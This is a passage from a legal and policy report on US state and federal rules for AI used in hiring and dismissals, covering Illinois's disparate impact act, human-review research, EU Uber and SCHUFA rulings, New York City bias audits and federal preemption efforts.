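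On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then declined to investigate disparate impact charges and dismissed some of its own lawsuits or claims, according to *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay* (Christlieb, Topic and colleagues, 2026). Gail Eisenberg, president of an Illinois association of employees' lawyers, said its members had taken over cases the EEOC dropped.

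On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, gave the retreat a legal basis. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, had itself discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

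*Ricci* shows that employers who fear a claim for one kind of discrimination may commit another kind. An employer can often avoid both by checking that a test measures the job before using it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the central question about any screening device under disparate impact law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The question is especially useful for AI, because an employer may be unable to explain why its software rejected someone.

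The opinion is least convincing on the employer's defense. Title VII requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Under the opinion, selection tests are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. That shifts much of the burden back to applicants, even though Congress in 1991 overrode a Supreme Court decision that had placed it on them.

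The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, and workers can still bring private lawsuits under Title VII. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court. Reed Smith's *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact* warns employers not to assume that less federal scrutiny means no legal risk.

The retreat continued in October, when the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The agency also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

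### What SB 3777 adds

The Department of Human Rights initiated SB 3777 to preserve disparate impact claims in Illinois. Senator Adriane Johnson introduced the bill on February 5, 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had postponed it three times by mid-April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3777* (2026). WAND (2026) reported that it later passed the Senate 41–14 and the House 72–38. The legislature finished work on the bill about a week before the Justice Department's opinion, so legislators were reacting to Trump's order and the EEOC's conduct.

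The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744* prohibits employers, employment agencies and unions from using "criteria or methods" that have the effect of subjecting people to discrimination. The rule applies even where no AI is used, so it covers diploma requirements, fixed scoring formulas and Amazon-style counts of idle minutes. It also protects "individuals", which clearly includes applicants.

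As under Title VII, the employer must justify its criteria, and the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. The act puts the burden of proving that alternative on the worker, although *Several Changes Likely Coming to Illinois Employment Laws* (2026), by the employer-side law firm FordHarrison, says the employer must effectively also prove that no better policy exists.

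Workers have an easier task than under Title VII in two ways. They can challenge "groups of practices" together, which helps when several tools filter applicants and nobody outside the company knows which one caused a gap. They also don't have to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative.

The act also covers arrest and conviction records. Christlieb and colleagues expect this to matter for criminal background checks, which by their nature exclude people with records. An employer that automates those checks will need to be ready to justify them, even though the EEOC is withdrawing its guidance on such checks.

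The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *SB3777* (2026), published in March, describes a clause making federal law "the floor, not the ceiling" for civil rights in Illinois, but the enacted text omits it. If the Supreme Court adopts the Justice Department's view of business necessity, an employer could urge Illinois courts to read the same words in SB 3777 the same way. A worker could respond that legislators passed the act to resist that view, but the omitted clause would have been a stronger argument.

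The act also appears to contain a drafting error. The Human Rights Act limits the term "civil rights violation" to acts listed in certain sections, and legislators didn't add the new employment section, 2-103.5, to the list. An employer could argue that nobody can file a charge under the new section. A court would probably reject that argument, because the section itself declares the conduct a civil rights violation. Legislators also changed the general definition of unlawful discrimination to include discrimination "by purpose or effect", which gives workers another way to bring the same claim.

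### When SB 3777 takes effect

Pritzker signed the bill on July 31, 2026. Kilpatrick's *Illinois Enacts Civil Rights Safeguard Act* (2026) and Windy City Times' *Illinois human rights protections strengthened by newly signed bipartisan legislation* (2026) give its effective date as January 1, 2027, but the General Assembly's copy gives June 1, 2027.

The later date is probably right. Under the Illinois constitution, a bill that passes after May 31 can't take effect before June 1 of the next year unless three-fifths of each chamber approves an earlier date. FordHarrison says SB 3777 passed on June 1, and the act doesn't set an earlier date. A cautious employer would still prepare for January, but the new law may not protect workers whose employers act in the spring of 2027.

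### A tool that passes 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another

Suppose an insurer in Peoria uses AI to score applicants' recorded answers for a call-center job and rejects everyone below a cutoff. If 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants pass, the Black applicants' pass rate is about 67% of the white applicants' rate, which is below the four-fifths (80%) rule of thumb.

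A rejected Black applicant must first show that chance is unlikely to explain the gap in pass rates. If both groups had the same chance of passing, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates would be about 7 percentage points. The actual gap is 20 points, or 2.8 standard errors, and courts often treat gaps above about two standard errors as significant. With only ten applicants in each group, six and four passes would give the same ratio, but the gap would be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

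The table shows what each side must then prove.

| | HB 3773 (AI only) | SB 3777 | Title VII | Justice Department's reading of Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's first step | AI had a discriminatory effect | One or more practices had a discriminatory effect | A particular practice caused the gap | The practice itself, not outside factors, caused the gap |
| Employer's defense | None stated | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Rational, convenient or helpful; tests presumed job-related |
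| Applicant's reply | None stated | Another practice would meet the need with less discriminatory effect | Employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | Specific evidence of an available, equally effective alternative with less impact |

Under SB 3777, the insurer needs evidence that the score is related to job performance. It might show that current staff with higher scores solve more callers' problems on the first attempt. It will probably lose if it has never checked whether the two are related.

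Suppose the insurer has checked, but the applicant's expert finds that the score partly rewards fast speech. Without that component, 57 white and 51 Black applicants would pass, a ratio of 0.89, and the score would predict performance just as well. The applicant should win under SB 3777. Under Title VII, she would also have to show that the insurer refuses to use the revised score, which is difficult if she discovered that alternative only during the lawsuit.

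Under the Justice Department's reading, the insurer might win without any study. Call-center staff talk to customers, so a score based on speech is at least plausibly relevant. The insurer could also blame the gap on outside factors, such as differences in the applicants' previous jobs. That argument is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because Duke Power had not caused the gap in diploma rates between Black and white workers.

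Timing and access to evidence may decide the case. If the insurer rejects her in March 2027, she will probably have to rely on HB 3773 and argue about whether it allows a defense. She also won't know the two pass rates, because HB 3773 doesn't require employers to test their tools or publish results. To get the rates, she would need the Department of Human Rights to investigate or a court to order disclosure. The EEOC is unlikely to investigate for her. She could still sue under Title VII, but the Justice Department wants plaintiffs to establish causation from the start of a case, before the employer hands over its records.

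### Responses to the bias bill

Civil rights groups celebrated SB 3777 at an event in Chicago on August 12. Adam Slade of the Illinois Black Advocacy Initiative said discrimination "can hide inside a hiring algorithm", Windy City Times reported. Women Employed's *Illinois Leaders Gather to Celebrate Governor's Signage* (2026) quotes Eisenberg as saying that the act will not leave workers, employers or judges "guessing about what our state law requires". The act does make the basic rule clear, but it is less clear how closely Illinois courts will follow federal decisions. Unions had a smaller public role, and none of the speakers Women Employed quoted represented one.

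Lawyers for employers were mostly calm. FordHarrison told clients that "realistically, nothing is changing", because disparate impact was already a recognized form of discrimination. Christlieb and colleagues were more cautious because the act gives workers an independent claim under state law and the department may enforce it actively. They recommend that employers audit their practices with a lawyer to keep the results privileged. HR Dive noted that Trump's 2025 order also told the attorney general to consider challenging such state laws, so Illinois may have to defend the act against federal preemption.

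### Bills that stalled

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4980* (2026) would have gone further than any of these measures on human review, but only for public employers and their contractors. It would have barred them from using automated decision-making systems for specified functions without "meaningful and continuing human review". It would also have required them to assess each system's impact before using it, at least every two years afterward, and before any material change. Workers and applicants could have sued. A House committee approved the bill 18–9 on March 19, but it went back to the Rules Committee on April 17 without a floor vote.

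HB 5116 would have required annual impact assessments from employers and other organizations that use automated systems for important decisions. It stalled too, so Illinois employers can be liable for a biased tool but have no duty to check it for bias. Two broader bills also failed to advance. HB 1154 would have added damages for pain and suffering to the Human Rights Act, and SB 3502 would have required a good reason for nearly every firing, whether a person or software made the decision.

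The "Tech" in SB 454's label, "Employment-Tech", means technical, but some lists of AI bills may include the bill because of that label. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0454* (2025) shows that the bill as introduced made a technical change to a section on the short title of a collective bargaining law and had nothing to do with AI. Senator David Koehler filed an amendment in April 2026, but the label is not evidence that the amendment concerns AI.

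Legislators did pass one narrower limit on automated management. A bill Pritzker signed in July prohibits school administrators from using AI to evaluate teachers (Szalinski, 2026).

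## Whether human review, notices and bias audits work

The new state laws mostly depend on people to catch the software's mistakes. A California manager has to check a score before firing someone because of it, and applicants in Colorado and Connecticut get a notice that may prompt them to object. But in experiments, people who review biased recommendations tend to follow them. In New York City, which has required notices and bias audits since 2023, researchers found them at very few employers. Most of this evidence comes from hiring, so it is a less reliable guide to dismissals.

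### An experiment with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, recruited American adults online and analyzed the choices of 528 of them.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who avoided him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so their choices showed which group they favored.

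Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of simulated AI recommendations. One set was neutral. Another had a moderate bias, based on what the researchers had measured in three real language models. The most biased set recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner.

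| AI recommendations | Share favoring white men | Estimated chance that a participant favored white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white men | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the software's preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it about 90 percent of the time, or about 85 percent for low-paid jobs such as housekeeper.

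These figures leave out the 15 percent of rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. They therefore describe people who were paying at least some attention.

The study shows that a person who chooses fairly alone may stop doing so after seeing a biased recommendation. Participants chose evenly without AI, but that doesn't show that ordinary recruiters are unbiased. The participants knew they were in a study, and Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which real employers gave 50 percent more callbacks to résumés with white-sounding names.

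### What reduced the effect

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés. This test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, and employers often use it in bias training. Those who took it first were up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. This is weak evidence that such training works, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

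Distrust of the software gave participants only limited protection against its bias. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, a severe bias that matched common stereotypes moved choices by only 4 percent on average, but an equally severe bias against the stereotypes moved them by 49 percent. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told HR Dive that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". In a 2024 experiment with 260 people, which Wilson and colleagues discuss, participants also relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

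That is a problem for SB 947. Corroboration may catch a fault such as a broken conveyor, but a reviewer who checks one dismissal at a time will rarely see bias. Participants in the study could see that the AI had recommended both white men and neither Black man, but a manager who sees only one warehouse picker's score of 78 can't tell whether the software generally gives older pickers lower scores.

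### Why dismissals may be different

Supervisors reviewing a real dismissal could be more or less careful than the experiment's participants. The participants had never met the candidates and lost nothing by following the AI, since all four qualified men were equally suitable. A supervisor may know the employee well, and firing a good worker hurts the employer, so the supervisor has a reason to question a bad score.

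On the other hand, the supervisor may already want to dismiss the employee, or may have little time. A 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, cited by SmarterArticles, found that people become complacent about automation when they handle several tasks at once. A shift manager who approves dismissals between other duties works under those conditions.

Employers could reduce the score's influence by having the reviewer assess the evidence before seeing the score. The Washington study didn't test this, but its participants chose evenly when they had no recommendation. SB 947 allows this procedure but doesn't require it.

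### Whether a reviewer's signature is a decision

Critics of human review argue that the manager only confirms a result, because a vendor has built the model and someone else in the company has set the cutoff before the manager sees a score. In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation", because the person is there mainly to approve the software's output. He warned that laws on fully automated decisions could fail to cover decisions approved this way.

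The reviewer may also end up taking the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, another researcher, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, though here the person takes the damage and the system is protected. SmarterArticles applies both ideas to SB 947 and concludes that the reviewer could be treated in law as having made a decision that others had effectively made.

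In June 2021 Amazon said it would average its "time off task" measure over a longer period, to give "more signal and less noise". That change could affect every warehouse worker's score, whereas a human reviewer can help only the worker whose case they are reading.

The best defense of human review is that it makes someone responsible and creates a record. If a manager has to confirm a dismissal, the employee's lawyer can ask what the manager looked at and why it was convincing. The lawyer has no such witness if a cutoff score triggers the dismissal automatically. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues don't recommend removing people from these decisions, because people can be held accountable and can respond to unusual circumstances.

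But SB 947 provides only part of this benefit, because it doesn't require employers to name the reviewer or keep a record of the review. The critics would be mostly right about the act if it didn't also shift the burden of proof, which encourages employers to keep a record anyway.

### Uber's symbolic reviewers

European courts have already decided whether a human reviewer was more than a formality. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Four Uber drivers relied on this restriction after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

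Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company's protocols required them to consider other facts besides the software's findings. As described, this process was stricter than SB 947 requires, since a California employer needs only one reviewer, who can use the system's own data.

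The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on April 4, 2023, that Uber had dismissed three of the four drivers by solely automated means. Uber hadn't explained what its employees contributed to the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court as finding the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account.

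The Uber case is the most relevant evidence for SB 947 because it concerns people losing their work. It shows that a court can examine what the reviewers did, not just the company's written procedure. The drivers won largely because Uber couldn't show what its reviewers had done, and California's burden of proof could put an employer in the same position. A California employer that wants to show its review was genuine would be wise to talk to the employee first, although SB 947 doesn't require it. But an interview proves only that a person took part in the review, not that they reached the right conclusion.

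The ruling also showed a weakness in European law. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed had no such right, even if the software had played a crucial part. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's privacy regulator, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that wasn't fully automated. California's privacy rules have the same weakness as the Dutch ruling, but SB 947 mostly avoids it.

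In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to explain in time why it had dismissed two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the order. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, from the drivers' union ADCU, says the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information. If one of the world's largest gig companies could delay under that threat, SB 947's $500 penalty is unlikely to persuade a reluctant employer.

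A newer Dutch case goes beyond dismissals. The foundation WIE International is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, it accuses Uber of setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without meaningful human involvement. The foundation's economists estimate, in preliminary work, that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in their data earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are one side's allegations, but the case could extend the "solely automated" test to pay and work assignments, which SB 947 lets software decide.

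### SCHUFA and the scores that others rely on

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores loan applicants but leaves the final decision to lenders. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave only a general description and argued that the lender had made the decision.

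The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither the lender nor the agency would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants for an employer. The phrase "draws strongly" in *SCHUFA* is close to California's idea of primary reliance, but SB 947 requires the employer to check the score and puts no duties on the vendor. Under *SCHUFA*, the company that produced the score may have to justify it, and usually only that company can.

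The court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to know how the system had used her data, in terms she could understand. If a company claims its method is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or judge, who decides what the person can see. Connecticut's trade-secret exception for notices does not require this review.

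EU legislators have also gone further than the GDPR for gig workers. A 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override them, and the directive protects those people from punishment for doing so. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. SB 947 has none of these requirements for reviewers and doesn't cover contractors, so it would not have helped the Uber drivers.

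### New York City's notices and audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, an employer must have an independent auditor test them for bias and must post a summary online. It must also repeat the audit each year and tell candidates that it uses the tools. The law doesn't cover dismissals.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out when a tool is covered. The employer must do at least one of the following:

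- rely exclusively on the tool's output
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a human judgment

DLA Piper says candidates can opt out by asking for an alternative process. But Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), note that employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example as an accommodation for a disability.

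The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the federal four-fifths rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer could still use the tool under that law if the ratio were 0.5. Other discrimination laws would still apply.

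### Very few employers posted anything

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used these tools, and others may have emailed their notices to candidates. An employer could also have decided that its software was never the most important criterion, so the law didn't apply to it. Two companies could use the same product in the same city and have different duties, depending on how they described their hiring process. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

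SB 947 could easily have the same problem as New York's law, because one plausible meaning of "primarily" is close to New York's test, which is whether the output outweighs every other criterion. Colorado and Connecticut set lower thresholds, which leave employers less room to exclude themselves, but employers there also decide for themselves whether software affected the outcome.

Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on the same project, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use New York's notices and audits. The states have improved on the notices by requiring some to reach the person affected. Colorado's notice after an unfavorable decision must reach the applicant, and SB 947's notice must reach the dismissed employee. But Colorado's notice before a decision can still be a public posting, which applicants may miss as easily as New Yorkers did.

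### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that over 98 percent used software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law.

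In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is evidence that audits can find disparities, though a low ratio for a small group may be due to chance. The low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared all men with all women.

The published ratios may still be too favorable, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the ratio rises to 1. The published ratio of 0.8 could therefore come from a fairly biased tool or one with no gap.

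Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

Even complete data may not describe the employer that posts the audit. Auditors can pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so a company's audit may include little or no data on its own applicants. When an employer has too little data, auditors can use test data instead. At least one audit relied on randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

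The law's method for auditing scoring tools is also flawed. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often interview only the highest scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the tool gets a perfect impact ratio of 1, even if nearly all of the top scores go to men.

The audits don't have to cover age or disability either, so the employers' audits wouldn't have addressed the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*. They also can't show whether a tool predicts good work, and a tool that scores everyone at random would probably pass.

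### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's summary, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible, had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

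The agency relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75 percent of the calls. The agency also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to prepare for more investigations and higher penalties, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) listed the comptroller's findings among three developments employers should know about. Any improvement depends on the agency keeping its promises, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they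 published in 2025.

States that leave enforcement to a public agency may see similar failures. The city missed most of the problems even though it is fairly easy to check whether a posted audit contains the required numbers. Disputes over how much weight a manager gave to a score will be harder to judge. An agency that waits for complaints will probably hear least about the employers that disclose nothing, because people who never received a notice may not know to complain. It could instead ask a sample of employers which tools they use and compare the answers with the notices they have sent.

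### Whether states were right to avoid audits

None of the four states requires private employers to audit these tools for bias. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a wider shift away from audit mandates, to which Colorado's rewrite of its law contributed. New York's record seems to support not requiring audits, but many of its problems come from the design of its law, which lets employers decide whether they are covered, accepts poor data and requires no response to a bad result.

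Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant win damages larger than the city's fines. *Null Compliance* notes that publishing gives employers no legal protection. This may help explain why nearly all the ratios in the paper's smaller sample were above 0.8, since employers with lower ratios could have kept them private.

To make audits more useful, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit them to a public agency in a standard format, that the agency post them all in one place, and that auditors cover more protected groups. Legislators could also require employers to base audits on their own results and the cutoff they actually apply. The case for this requirement is strongest in Illinois, where employers are already liable for a tool's discriminatory effect.

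Audits would be less useful for dismissals at small employers. A company that fires six people a year can't draw a reliable conclusion from the difference between two groups, although a vendor might be able to by pooling several customers' data. A warehouse that dismisses 300 people a year, as Amazon's in Baltimore once did, has enough cases to compare dismissal rates by race, sex and age. SB 947 would require a manager to review each dismissal, but it wouldn't require anyone to analyze the dismissals together.

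## Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, look for ways to withhold money from states that have them, and propose a national replacement to Congress. The order has not canceled any of the state laws described here. The Justice Department's main step against them has been joining xAI's lawsuit in Colorado, where a court order has paused enforcement.

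### What can displace a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes are supreme over state statutes, but a president's instructions to the executive branch are not. An executive order only tells agencies how to use powers they already have.

Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute that expressly overrides it. Courts may also infer preemption when a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. An agency's regulations can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution.

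Conditions on federal grants affect state AI laws less directly, because a state can refuse the conditions and keep its law, though it loses the grant. Congress has to authorize such conditions clearly, and it can't threaten to withhold so much money that states have no real choice.

### What Trump's order says

The order (Federal Register, 2025) says state laws create a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. It singles out only Colorado's 2024 act, which it says may force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order doesn't mention employment.

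The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may require companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. A ban on unintended discrimination could fall into the first category, and a requirement to notify applicants could fall into the second. A requirement for human review fits neither, but Commerce could still call it onerous.

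The order threatens two kinds of federal funding. States with laws on the list would lose any money left over from their share of a $42.45 billion federal broadband program after they pay for network construction, but only as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider whether they can legally give discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that agree not to enforce such a law while they receive the money.

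The order's exceptions apply only to the legislation that Trump's advisers must propose to Congress, so they don't stop the task force from suing. They cover child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and other topics to be decided later. None of them clearly protects a law on private employers, though the exception for government use might protect Connecticut's rule that state agencies assess AI systems before using them.

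### What the order had produced by December 2026

The Justice Department has supported xAI in two lawsuits. It joined the Colorado case in April, and in August it filed a statement backing xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The Minnesota law does not concern employment. The Litigation Task Force is separate from a newer group, which Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) describes as coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

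Commerce missed its March 11 deadline for the list and still hadn't published it on April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It is unclear whether Commerce has finished it since. Under the order, the broadband condition applies only to states with listed laws, and the Federal Communications Commission doesn't have to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models until Commerce publishes the list.

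The broadband money has also moved slowly. In March, NTIA, the agency in charge, delayed its guidance on how states could spend about $21 billion and which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). On September 3, it let states spend some of the money on more construction but postponed decisions on other uses (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). On September 30, a group of six senators that included members of both parties and an independent sent a letter still asking for the rest of the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

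California accepted $1.4 billion from the BEAD program in November while disputing some of the conditions. The dispute is mainly about net neutrality and other telecom rules, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). The money is for construction, which the order's AI condition doesn't cover.

### The FTC's argument against Colorado

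The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made the most detailed federal argument against any of these laws. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, almost four months late, the FTC proposed a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI (FTC, 2026). The commissioners approved it 2–0.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the proposal. AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal deceives them. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, and federal law displaces it.

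In its announcement, the FTC criticizes Colorado's 2024 act, although Stateline pointed out that legislators had already repealed the act's discrimination provision. But the proposal also covers its replacement, SB 26-189. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the FTC believes developers will feel pressure to alter their products because they can share liability for discrimination.

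This argument is weak because a developer can obey both Colorado law and the federal ban on deception. Consider the hypothetical hiring tool that rewarded unbroken work histories. Suppose its developer stops counting employment gaps to reduce the risk of a discrimination claim in Colorado. If gaps did help predict performance, the tool is now less accurate, and the FTC could accuse the developer of deceiving employers who expected the best prediction. The developer can avoid this by telling employers about the change, since the FTC accepts that a truthful and prominent disclosure prevents deception. Colorado also requires developers to report significant updates to employers.

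The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to Section 5 because it makes secret changes more tempting. That argument is weak because the law pushes developers toward disclosure. Even if it succeeded, it would threaten the liability provision, not the notices employers must give applicants.

EPIC (2026) told the FTC that complying with a state consumer protection law is not deceptive. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment by letting the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. xAI also invokes the First Amendment against Colorado. EPIC and EFF both say the FTC has no power to preempt these laws.

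The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version yet. In a final statement, the FTC would tell companies how it plans to enforce Section 5, but a court would still have to decide whether Section 5 overrides any state law.

### Preemption bills in Congress

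Congress could settle the matter, and the effect on workplace laws would depend on the bill's wording. In May 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI or "automated decision systems", except laws that treat those systems the same as other systems. The ban would probably have blocked enforcement of a law like SB 947, but not of a ban on all discriminatory employment practices, like Illinois's SB 3777. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

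The main House proposal of 2026 is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The title of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) suggests a much broader measure.

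Most workplace laws regulate how an employer uses software, so the June wording would probably not override them. SB 947 puts no duties on developers. Colorado's and Connecticut's laws are more vulnerable because they require developers to give employers information about their products. A developer could argue that those duties regulate development. The states would answer that the duties apply because a company sells its product for employment decisions, not because it trained a model.

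Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The override could easily reach employment, depending on how the bill defines "state AI laws" and what it exempts. If the definition covers only AI, an employer could be exempt from Colorado's rules when it uses a machine-learning score but not when it uses a fixed points formula. A sentence preserving state employment and civil rights laws would avoid this.

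Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, and Democratic gains in the November elections will change who negotiates the next ones.

### How exposed each kind of law is

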